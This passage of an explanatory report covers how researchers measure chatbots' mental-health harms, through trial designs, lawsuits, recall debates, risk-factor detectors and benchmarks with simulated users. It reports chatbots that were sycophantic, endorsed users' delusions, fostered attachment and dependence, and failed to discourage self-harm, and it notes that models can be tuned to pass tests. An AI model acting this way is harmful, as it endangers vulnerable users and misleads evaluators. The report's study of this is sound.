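Long-term studies of a product need it to stay the same, or at least to change on known dates, as the supply of small magnets did. AI companies change their models often and sometimes drastically. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, checked how often models encourage intimacy, dependence or needlessly long conversations. The failure rate of Grok models on these checks fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. A two-year study of Grok users would therefore mix people who had used very different products.

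Researchers can keep the product from changing by running their own copy of an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-70B, but the results then describe a model that most people may no longer use. A company could instead keep the old version running for a randomly chosen group of users while everyone else gets the update. If the groups' health then diverged, the update would be the likely reason.

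### Harm that nobody records

Hospitals and complaint registers can record only harm that somebody notices and connects with the product. A person with a delusion may believe that only the chatbot understands them, and is unlikely to complain about it. Someone who has grown dependent on a companion app may look like a satisfied customer.

Some of the missing data on chatbot use would be easy to collect. Psychiatric hospitals could ask every new patient about it, which would also remove the bias from doctors asking only patients whose use they already suspect. With patients' consent, researchers could link medical records to chat logs. Screening chats without medical records is less informative, because a message that sounds psychotic may be part of a novel the user is writing.

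### Products that react to the user

A cigarette contains the same nicotine whatever the smoker's mood, but a chatbot may become gentler when its user seems low. Gentle replies and low moods would then appear together in its logs, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the gentle replies caused the low moods.

Statistical adjustment for mood does not solve the problem. A user's mood halfway through a conversation is a result of the chatbot's earlier replies and a cause of its later ones. If researchers ignore mood, they may mistake a mood that prompted a reply for an effect of that reply. If they hold mood constant, they remove any effect that the earlier replies had by changing it. Epidemiologists have methods for this situation, but these require data on everything that affects both the replies and the outcome, and chat logs omit some of those factors, such as whether the user slept.

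### Rare harms and misleading averages

If a harm strikes each participant with probability p, the chance that a trial of n people includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A trial needs about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people. If a trial of n people has no cases, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. A trial of about 1,000 people, the size of the one by Akbulut and colleagues, would therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, or 3 million people among a billion users.

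A single case of illness during a trial would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, because people also become ill without chatbots. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people would develop a condition during the trial anyway, and the chatbot doubles the risk. Researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Only the companies that run the largest chatbots could easily run a trial of that size.

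Researchers need far fewer participants if they know who is at risk. If all the cases occur in a vulnerable 1% of users, the rate in that group is 1 in 100, and a study of about 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But these are the people researchers have most reason to protect. A case-control study avoids exposing anyone, because it starts with people who are already ill and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar people who are well. It needs reliable records of that use, since patients may remember it differently once they suspect the chatbot made them ill.

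Averages can mislead about harms that are not rare at all. Suppose a chatbot improves the emotional health of 95% of its users by 0.05 standard deviations and worsens that of the other 5% by 0.95. The average effect is

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.

The trial would report no effect even though one user in 20 would be much worse off. Kirk and colleagues found average effects near zero for friendlier chatbots, which is compatible with this pattern but not evidence for it. The harm would widen the spread of scores by only about 2%, too little to detect reliably even among 2,000 people. Trials can detect such harm better by reporting how many people in each group got much worse, and by deciding in advance which vulnerable groups to examine separately.

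### Randomising the system instead of the message

A trial of blood-pressure treatment can compare two rules for adjusting the dose, even though patients on the same rule end up taking different amounts. Researchers can study chatbots in the same way. They randomly assign each person to a policy, the rule by which a system generates its replies, and then let the conversations develop. The estimated effect is

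average outcome under policy A − average outcome under policy B.

Researchers assign each user a chatbot policy before the first message, so the user's mood cannot influence the assignment. Later differences in what users write and how the chatbot responds are part of the policy's effect. Akbulut and colleagues used this design to compare chatbots with and without personal information. Researchers can use it to find which system does more harm, but not which sentence caused the harm.

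A trial's comparison between groups fails if one group can affect the other. For example, if a company retrains its model on ratings from all participants, one group's ratings can change the other group's chatbot, so the model has to stay frozen during the trial. A trial that compares two chatbots also needs a third group with no chatbot, or it will miss any harm that both chatbots cause.

Researchers can also set the dose of a suspected cause. Kirk and colleagues steered a model to five levels of friendliness, so that lonely participants could not end up with a warmer chatbot merely because they wanted one. The length of a trial also matters, because the gap in reliance between people who discussed personal problems and people who debated policy grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A one-week trial would have understated it.

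#### A micro-randomised trial

Unlike a trial that assigns one policy for the whole study, a micro-randomised trial can show when a particular kind of reply helps or harms, because the software makes a new random choice each time it could intervene. Researchers developed the design for health apps. In a six-week study published in 2019, Predrag Klasnja and colleagues used it to test an app that could, up to five times a day, suggest a short walk or a break from sitting. Over the whole study, a suggestion increased the number of steps that 44 adults took in the next half-hour by 14%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start and then faded. A before-and-after comparison could not have separated this fading from changes in the weather or in people's schedules.

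A similar trial could test whether a chatbot should offer a second explanation when a user says somebody has wronged them. Suppose 200 volunteers take part for 28 days. Up to three times a day, when a volunteer makes such a claim, the software randomly selects, with equal probability, either the chatbot's usual reply or one that adds an innocent explanation. An hour later, the volunteer is asked to rate how sure they are of the claim, from 0 to 100. One volunteer's day might look like this.

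| Time | What the volunteer writes about | Random choice | Certainty an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:10 | A colleague left her out of a meeting on purpose | Usual reply | 74 |
| 13:05 | Her sister's short text means she is angry | Second explanation | 58 |
| 21:40 | She sees no reason to go on | None, because the chatbot must offer crisis support | Not asked |

The schedule allows 200 × 28 × 3 = 16,800 choices. If a fifth of the moments for these choices never arise or are unsuitable, 13,440 choices remain, giving about 6,720 replies of each kind. The effect is the average certainty after a second explanation minus the average after a usual reply. If these averages were 61 and 66, the second explanation would have lowered certainty by 5 points.

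Randomising the replies works even though the chatbot reacts to the user. The software chooses at random between the two kinds of reply after the volunteer has written her message, so her mood beforehand is the same on average for both. Both kinds can still be tailored to what she wrote. Researchers can also check whether the effect is larger late at night or after a week of use.

The 13,440 answers come from only 200 people, so they carry less information than answers from 13,440 different people would. The design is also poor at detecting slow harm, because an hour is long enough to measure certainty about a text message but too short to measure emotional dependence, which may take months to develop. Researchers could combine the two approaches by assigning each person a policy for the whole study and randomising some individual replies within it.

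#### Release in stages

Drug companies test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands. An international meeting of AI researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026 recommended that real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health also expand gradually. If a company found no serious harm at each stage, it could rule out progressively lower rates of such harm.

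| Users with the new version | Highest plausible rate if no user comes to serious harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Some users in the larger stages will always become ill. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated in a 2019 meta-analysis that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about seven of 300,000 users would develop one in any month. The company should therefore choose at random which users get the new version first, and compare them with those still waiting.

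Releasing an update to a small group of users first does not help if the company measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Each stage of the release also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. Waiting several months for every update would delay improvements, including safety fixes, so a company might reserve the full process for changes to a model's personality, memory or voice.

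### The ethical limit

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot that they expect to cause psychosis, even if the trial would teach them a lot. Kirk and colleagues had ethics committee approval, obtained informed consent and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Akbulut and colleagues detected their model's emotional escalation in a two-day pilot with 119 people. After the main trial, they told participants which version each had used and offered to delete their data.

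These precautions are right, but they mean that trials tend to study safer chatbots than the ones people use at home. A trial that finds no harm therefore does not show that chatbots with fewer restraints are safe.

Researchers have more freedom to remove a suspected cause, for example by asking heavy users to cut down, and they can stop early if participants get worse. Companies can generally compare versions of a product on their customers without the ethics review a university would require, so they can run the largest experiments with the least outside scrutiny.

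### Forum posts as an early warning

People may write online about harms that hospitals do not record. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using software that found recurring themes without being told which to look for. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

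The researchers then tested whether anyone could have spotted the trend at the time. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, measures how common a theme has been so far and raises an alert if

average frequency in new posts > β × average frequency in earlier posts,

where β is the increase that the researchers are willing to ignore. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated every day, would sooner or later raise a false alarm. PuLSE uses tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however long the monitoring continues. It would have detected the growth in emotional engagement in October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's sycophancy became a public issue.

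Forum posts can also show that a small share of use matters a lot to people. Dai and colleagues cite a report that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. People who had lost a companion had more reason to complain than people who had lost help with spreadsheets, so the share of complaints is better evidence of how strongly these users felt than of how many there were.

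Emotional posts can increase without an increase in harm. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The alert would have been a reason to investigate, as reports of a drug's side effects are.

Dai and colleagues also knew which trend had turned out to matter. Someone monitoring the forum live would have received alerts about harmless trends too, and had to decide which to follow up. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they post what they find worth posting. The researchers do not claim that GPT-4o caused the increase, because OpenAI introduced other features at about the same time, including memory and a new voice mode.

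### Lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have to decide cases without waiting for a study of 470,000 people. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, then began to confide in it, and eventually asked it for help in ending his life. OpenAI responded that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

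In February 2026, the court agreed to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* and a suit by Allan Brooks. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, the number of cases had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

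The cases still depend first on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove a defect but not carelessness. OpenAI calls it a software-based service. In a similar Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let claims about a companion chatbot's design go ahead. National Law Review reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product for those claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the design was defective. Mondaq adds that the court in *Raine* had not yet ruled on duty, defect or causation.

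Causation will probably decide many of the cases that reach a jury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that claims of negligence and wrongful death will depend on causation and on the facts of each case. Families who sue AI companies have one advantage over people who sue social-media companies, because a chat log can show exactly what the user read. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. This count is good evidence of what the conversations contained, but it cannot show what the boy would have done without them.

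In cases about toxic chemicals, some US courts have used population studies to fill this gap. If exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by RR, the share of exposed patients who owe their illness to the exposure is roughly

(RR − 1) / RR.

When the relative risk (RR) is 2, 50% of illnesses among exposed people are attributable to the chemical, so any higher value makes it more likely than not that the chemical caused an exposed patient's illness. No comparable figure exists for suicide or psychosis among chatbot users. An average RR would also be a weak guide to one user's case, because exposure differs so much between users.

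Plaintiffs must also connect the harmful replies to the product's design. According to National Law Review, this is difficult because no programmer writes a language model's individual replies, which makes it hard to identify the defect or a safer alternative. Experts could address this by running the user's messages many times through both the version he used and a version with stronger safeguards. If the original encouraged self-harm in 30 of 100 runs and the alternative in 2, the design clearly affected the replies. The test becomes less realistic after the first reply that differs from the real one, because the user might then have written something else.

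State governments may have an easier task, because they can avoid the problem of individual causation when their claims concern what a company did or told the public, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their accusations resembled those in earlier cases against Meta.

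### The case for recalls

Some products leave the market after few injuries. In October 2016, Samsung recalled about 1.9 million Galaxy Note7 phones in the United States after 96 reports of overheating batteries, or about one for every 20,000 phones. Thirteen of the reports involved burns, and nobody demanded a randomised trial before the recall. Advocates of similar caution with chatbots can point to the almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project has collected, some of them far worse than a burn, and ask why software should get more leniency than a battery.

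One difficulty is that people become psychotic or suicidal without ever using a chatbot, whereas a battery fire always involves a battery. At the rate Jongsma and colleagues found, about 270,000 people in a billion would develop a psychotic disorder each year even without chatbots. Many would have used a chatbot shortly beforehand, simply because so many people do. Even a large number of case reports therefore does not show how many cases are additional.

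A recall would also take away benefits. Samsung's customers could switch to another phone, but someone who uses a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist may have no substitute. Nobody has measured how many people chatbots harm or protect, but if they seriously harmed 100,000 people a year and prevented equally serious harm to 200,000, withdrawing them would do more damage than leaving them in place.

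Some features may still be unjustified even when the total effect is uncertain. Most recalls lead to a repair or replacement rather than a ban, and a company can repair a chatbot for all its users within days. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update without waiting for proof that it had made anyone ill. A few transcripts of a chatbot encouraging self-harm are enough reason for a company to remove that behaviour, because no plausible benefit would be lost.

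The decision is harder when users value the behaviour that may be harming them. Complaints after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o suggest that a sudden change can itself distress people attached to a chatbot. A company could instead introduce the change gradually, to users in random order, and measure whether those who lose the warmer version fare better or worse than those who still have it.

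## Measuring the behaviour of the model instead of the harm to the user

A company can check a chatbot's replies for risky behaviour, such as claiming to miss the user, long before anyone knows whether a user has come to harm. Such tests have found large differences between models and more risky behaviour in longer conversations. Nobody has yet shown that a better score means fewer people are harmed.

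### Why measure risk factors

Warm meat makes food poisoning more likely, so a restaurant inspector checks the temperature of the fridge instead of waiting for customers to fall ill. A warm fridge is a risk factor, an observable condition or behaviour that makes harm more likely without being harm itself.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft, apply this idea to chatbots in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that psychological harm depends on circumstances a company cannot see and may build up over many conversations. The chatbot's replies are available immediately, and they are the part of the conversation the company controls. An affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and deepen another's dependence, so the researchers do not label any single reply as harmful.

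Food inspectors can judge risk from temperature because microbiologists have measured how fast bacteria grow at different temperatures. AI companies can't yet judge the risk of dependence from the number of affectionate replies a model gives, because nobody has measured how much each reply adds to that risk.

### Microsoft's risk-factor detector

Akpinar and colleagues chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, that they could define narrowly, and that a reader can recognise in a single reply.

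| Risk factor | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Says it is self-aware or wants to go on existing |
| Claiming human experience | Describes a childhood, family or hobbies of its own |
| Claiming physical embodiment | Says it has a body or is sitting next to the user |
| Claiming emotions | Says it feels sad or misses the user |
| Attachment reinforcement | Asks the user to stay because it would be lonely |
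| Human-replacement encouragement | Presents itself as better than human company |
| Unconditional-agreement promise | Promises to take the user's side whatever the evidence |
| Privacy-violation encouragement | Helps the user to spy on somebody |

Ordinary politeness, such as "I'm happy to help", and explanations of theories of consciousness do not count. The list also leaves out flattery and the endorsement of delusions. A chatbot could tell a user that his theory will overturn physics without triggering any of the eight items on the list. Yet in the logs of delusional spirals, chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in more than a third of their messages.

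#### Training on synthetic conversations

Few real conversations are labelled for these behaviours, so the researchers generated and labelled their own. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single messages and 300 short conversations designed to provoke it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered most of them. Another model, usually GPT-5.4, then judged each reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies and 373,873 labels, only 2.7% of which were positive.

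One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. With only one annotator, the study cannot show whether other people would distinguish politeness from a claim of emotion in the same way.

#### A cheap filter and an expensive judge

Asking a language model to judge every reply would be expensive, so the detector works in two steps. The first step turns a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. For each behaviour, a simple statistical model uses these numbers to estimate how likely the reply is to contain that behaviour. The researchers set the threshold low so that this filter misses few cases, although it also raises many false alarms. In the second step, a language model judges only the replies that the filter picked out, and the detector flags a behaviour only if the language model also finds it.

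Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. On replies that the researchers had kept back for testing, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.76. If 100 replies contained a behaviour, a detector with these scores would find 76 of them and raise about 12 false alarms, because 76 is 86% of 88. F1 combines the two measures and is low if either of them is low:

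F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The formula gives 0.81 for these figures. The paper reports 0.79 because it averages the separate F1 scores for each behaviour. A language model judging every reply scored 0.77, so the filter saved money without making the results worse. All the detectors scored lowest on claims of emotion, with F1 below 0.6.

The detector's precision falls when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of every 1,000 everyday replies, and the detector wrongly flags one of every 1,000 other replies. Among 100,000 replies, it would find 76 of the 100 real cases but also raise about 100 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

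#### Flags in real conversations

Akpinar and colleagues then ran the detector on conversations with real users. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies to people who had experienced delusions, and in 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of general conversations with ChatGPT.

The 1.5% is puzzling because the judge alone flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat replies. The detector flags a behaviour only if the judge agrees, so it should flag hardly any replies that the judge alone would not. If the 0.4% is right, the contrast between the two sets of conversations is even larger than it looks.

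The contrast is still not evidence that the flagged behaviours harm people. The replies to people with delusions came from excerpts that other researchers had selected because a chatbot behaved badly in them, so a high rate was likely. Most of these replies came from GPT-4o, while those in WildChat came from older models. All the people with delusions had reported harm, so there was no way to test whether the flags distinguish harmed users from unharmed ones.

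When the chatbot reinforced attachment in one reply, its next reply was about 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, the ratio was 3.6. Different flagged behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

Clustering could mean that a chatbot which starts behaving this way tends to continue, but differences between conversations could produce the same result. Suppose a fifth of conversations are romantic, and the chatbot reinforces attachment in 10% of its replies in romantic conversations and never in others. The average rate is then 2%, but the rate after a flagged reply is five times as high, at 10%, even though no reply influenced the next. In either case, the clustering is a pattern in the model's output, and it could be the same for a user who enjoyed a month of romantic role-play and then lost interest as for one who stopped seeing his friends.

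Role-play also makes the detectors less reliable. In conversations from the companion app Replika, the language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of these contained stage directions, such as descriptions of a hug, and it is debatable whether writing one amounts to claiming a body.

### Checking models against a design code

A company can test a model on a fixed set of messages before releasing it. Huang and colleagues built *EUDAIMONIA* for such tests, basing it on a code of conduct for chatbots. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, should not manufacture intimacy or replace human relationships, and should not prolong conversations beyond what the user needs. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

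The researchers drew up the code after two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and discussions with safety staff at AI companies. They also worked with lawyers involved in court cases over young users who had died by suicide or been drawn into inappropriate sexual relationships with chatbots. They acknowledge that these cases are too few to establish the size of the risk. They base several rules on older research about people, which found that flattery, agreement and sharing personal details make people like one another.

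Of the test's 969 opening messages, 322 are real messages from WildChat and 647 are messages that AI models rewrote from real ones to make bad replies more likely. Seven people who tried to pick the real message from a pair were right only 29% of the time, so the rewritten messages apparently looked more human than the real ones.

Each of the 3,147 checks pairs a message with a rule that ChatGPT or another older model broke when answering it. A model's violation rate is the share of these checks it fails. Everyday conversations would contain far fewer messages that prompt such failures. Among 26 models, the rate ranged from 67.3% for Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7. More capable models did not always do better, and letting a model reason for longer before replying made almost no difference. Models most often failed to say that they were AI when a user seemed to be treating them as a person.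 Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks for this.

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. These are some of the results.

| Model | Checks failed, opening message | Checks failed, longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
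| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Of the 15 models with results for both shorter and longer conversations, 13 had a higher failure rate in the longer ones. Part of the increase comes from the method. A model failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule, so more replies meant more chances to fail. The researchers had also picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one was not.

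The rates also depend on which model judges the replies. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, found tactics for prolonging the conversation in 49.3% of the replies checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. The two judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so the test is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how often one misbehaves. A single check is unreliable, because slight rewording of a message changed the verdict in 21.9% of cases.

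### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would have replied to people who became delusional. It used 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations, drawn from the chat logs that Moore and colleagues had already analysed. For each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. A judge scored the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic affection. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next real message.

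| Source of replies | Delusional content | Relationship-building | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

Every model did better than the original conversations in these three categories, even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had chosen excerpts where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same reply will often be less bad by chance. The original chatbots may also have had stored memories or hidden instructions that the test left out. GPT-5.4 still did much better than the retested GPT-4o, which is a fairer comparison. However, larger and newer models were not reliably better.

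Adding more of the earlier conversation made some behaviours worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. After allowing for how often the chatbot had already misbehaved, the researchers found that 100 extra messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points. Tests based on an opening message or a short excerpt may therefore make a model look safer than it is for its heaviest users.

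The automated judge was right about 78% of the time, which is good enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones. Replaying old conversations is also limited because the user might never have written the later messages if a better model had questioned the delusion at the start. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

Most such tests send messages to the model through a programming interface (API) rather than the app that the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT and found large differences. An app may add instructions or memories that change the replies, so tests through the API may not show what users encounter.

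### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also have a language model play the user, which lets them test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and situation. It then wrote the user's messages for each scenario, with symptoms getting worse in stages.

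Four models answered the messages, for a total of 157,054 turns. GPT-5-mini classed 37% of the replies it rated as ones that would make the situation worse. Models generally did better when the crisis was obvious. At the first stage, 76% of GPT-5's replies were helpful, compared with 93% at the fourth. In one suicide scenario, a user described setting up automatic bill payments, writing down passwords and leaving documents in a folder for a niece. Gemma 3 missed the warning signs and called this practical and brave.

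Such tests are useful for finding failures like that one, which a developer can fix without knowing how common it is. The 37% is much harder to interpret. GPT-5 had written all the users' messages in advance, so the simulated users deteriorated as scripted, however good the replies were. The judge also knew what harm each scenario was meant to lead to, which may have made harmless replies look worse. The models did worse with elderly users, but that could reflect how GPT-5 portrays elderly people.

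A simulated user can instead respond to each of the chatbot's replies. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 fictional people, checked by clinicians, who differ in their suicide risk and in how open they are about it. A language model plays each person in conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the researchers told the language model to write more like the person it was playing and to leave when a conversation stopped being useful. Testing one company's model costs about $220, far less than a trial with people.

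The automated judge in *VERA-MH* agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. This agreement supports the judge's ratings of the chatbot's replies but does not show that the simulated users are realistic. Belli and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for realism, because people talk to chatbots more directly than they talk to therapists. They left out race and withheld the simulated users' names from the model playing them, to reduce the risk that it would play stereotypes.

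#### How closely they resemble real people

Simulated users do not match ordinary users well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users. The models were too cooperative, wrote in too similar a style and lacked realistic frustration, which made the AI systems under test look more successful than they were with people. The models also gave more positive feedback than people did.

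The same fault could be serious in a mental health test. A cooperative simulated user might accept a crisis line number and calm down, whereas a real person might say they had already called and nobody helped. The test would never include the chatbot's reply to that objection, which is the reply that matters most.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concludes that simulated users can suggest possible failures but cannot reliably estimate how common those failures are. In one of its tests, some simulated users disclosed less when they had explicit control over their information, whereas real people disclose more. Vulnerable people may be even harder to imitate, since many hide their distress. *SimAI* (2026), which bases its simulated users on psychological models of how symptoms interact, also presents its results as evidence about the chatbot,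 not about patients.

Researchers could directly check how closely simulated users resemble real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups users' behaviours into clusters and compares how often real and simulated users fall into each. With consent, researchers could apply this method to the logs of people who became ill and see which of their behaviours the simulations never produce.

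### Whether better scores mean less harm

Reducing a risk factor does not always reduce the harm it predicts. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known risk factor for sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a randomised trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

Removing a chatbot's risky behaviours could also have unexpected effects. If a model is trained never to express warmth, lonely users might switch to a companion app with fewer safeguards. Akpinar and colleagues raise a similar concern about blocking harmful content outright.

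Experiments only partly support these measures. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that some of the behaviours on these lists increase attachment, though it found no detectable effect on health. Because attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, evaluators who count affectionate phrases could rate the wrong version as riskiest. Counts of manipulative cues were also a poor guide to how many people a model persuaded.

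*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the model's behaviour, the way people use it and what happens to them separately. If a chatbot starts endorsing more of a user's beliefs, its behaviour has changed. If the user then asks it for advice more often, their use has changed too. Neither change shows that the user is worse off.

### The missing validation study

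Akpinar and colleagues say that the most important next step is to link the model's behaviour over time to independently assessed outcomes. Existing studies have done parts of this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, but it measured how people used their companions, not what the companions said. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared usage records with well-being for 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot.

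Users of Ash answered questions in the app about sleep, relationships and inflated self-perception at the start and after four weeks. Those who used it on more days had slightly better scores at the end, while the number of messages they sent made no difference. The study shows that researchers can link usage records to outcomes. But the company behind Ash ran the study without a control group, and people who felt better may have been more willing to keep using the app.

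A validation study could recruit several thousand volunteers, including people with a history of mental illness, and follow them for a year. A detector would score the chatbot's replies each month. Clinicians who had not seen the scores would assess each volunteer's distress, dependence and false beliefs. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as getting worse, so that they could not later pick whichever outcome matched the scores.

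The order of events would be important, because a distressed user may provoke the replies that the detector flags. Akbulut and colleagues suggest cross-lagged panel models for questions of this kind. In a simple version, F is the number of flags in a month and H is the volunteer's distress at the end of it:

H(next month) = a × H(this month) + b × F(this month) + error

F(next month) = c × F(this month) + d × H(this month) + error.

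If b is above zero, flags predict later distress even among people who were equally distressed to begin with. If d is above zero, distress predicts later flags. Both could be true, as in a delusional spiral.

Even if users who received more of the flagged replies were more distressed, this would not prove that the replies caused the distress, because an event such as losing a job could lead to both. The researchers could test this by randomly assigning some volunteers to a version of the chatbot with fewer of the flagged behaviours. If those volunteers were less distressed than the rest, reducing the behaviours would have reduced harm, which is what a developer most needs to know.

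A measure could pass this test and still be useless for identifying which users have been harmed. Suppose 50 of 10,000 volunteers develop a serious problem, and a pattern of flags appears in the chats of 40 of them and of 500 others. The pattern would be a strong reason to change the model, but 93% of the people whose chats showed it would not have the problem.

### Privacy, values and training to the test

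Microsoft's detector scores only the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, which Akpinar and colleagues present as a privacy protection. They also recommend encrypting the results, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge individual users. Scoring only the replies gives limited protection because chatbots often repeat what people have told them. For example, a reply that begins by sympathising about a miscarriage discloses the miscarriage.

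The researchers also advise against having staff routinely read flagged conversations. Avoiding this protects users but makes it harder to notice when the detector starts making mistakes on new kinds of conversation. A validation study would need to go further and connect replies to a named person's health, so it should include only people who have agreed to that.

Measuring behaviour also requires deciding which behaviours count as bad. *EUDAIMONIA* penalises slang and phrases such as "we humans", which many users might consider harmless or even prefer. *EUDAIMONIA* acknowledges that the code reflects values not everyone shares. Behaviours that are easy to score are also more likely to be tested. For example, the code calls on companies to support limits on time spent with a chatbot, but *EUDAIMONIA* cannot check this from a single reply.

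Once a test score affects a company's reputation, the company's developers have a reason to train the model to pass the test. Belli and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *VERA-MH* generates new conversations for each run, but its 100 fictional people are public, so a developer could train a model to handle those people well while it still handles others badly.

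Huang and colleagues kept their longer conversations secret for this reason. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the opening messages were public, also had the two lowest failure rates on the secret conversations, so they had not merely memorised the published messages. But the secret conversations use the same rules and judge. A model could learn to avoid saying "I missed you" and find another way to make a user feel guilty for leaving, and neither set would necessarily reveal it.
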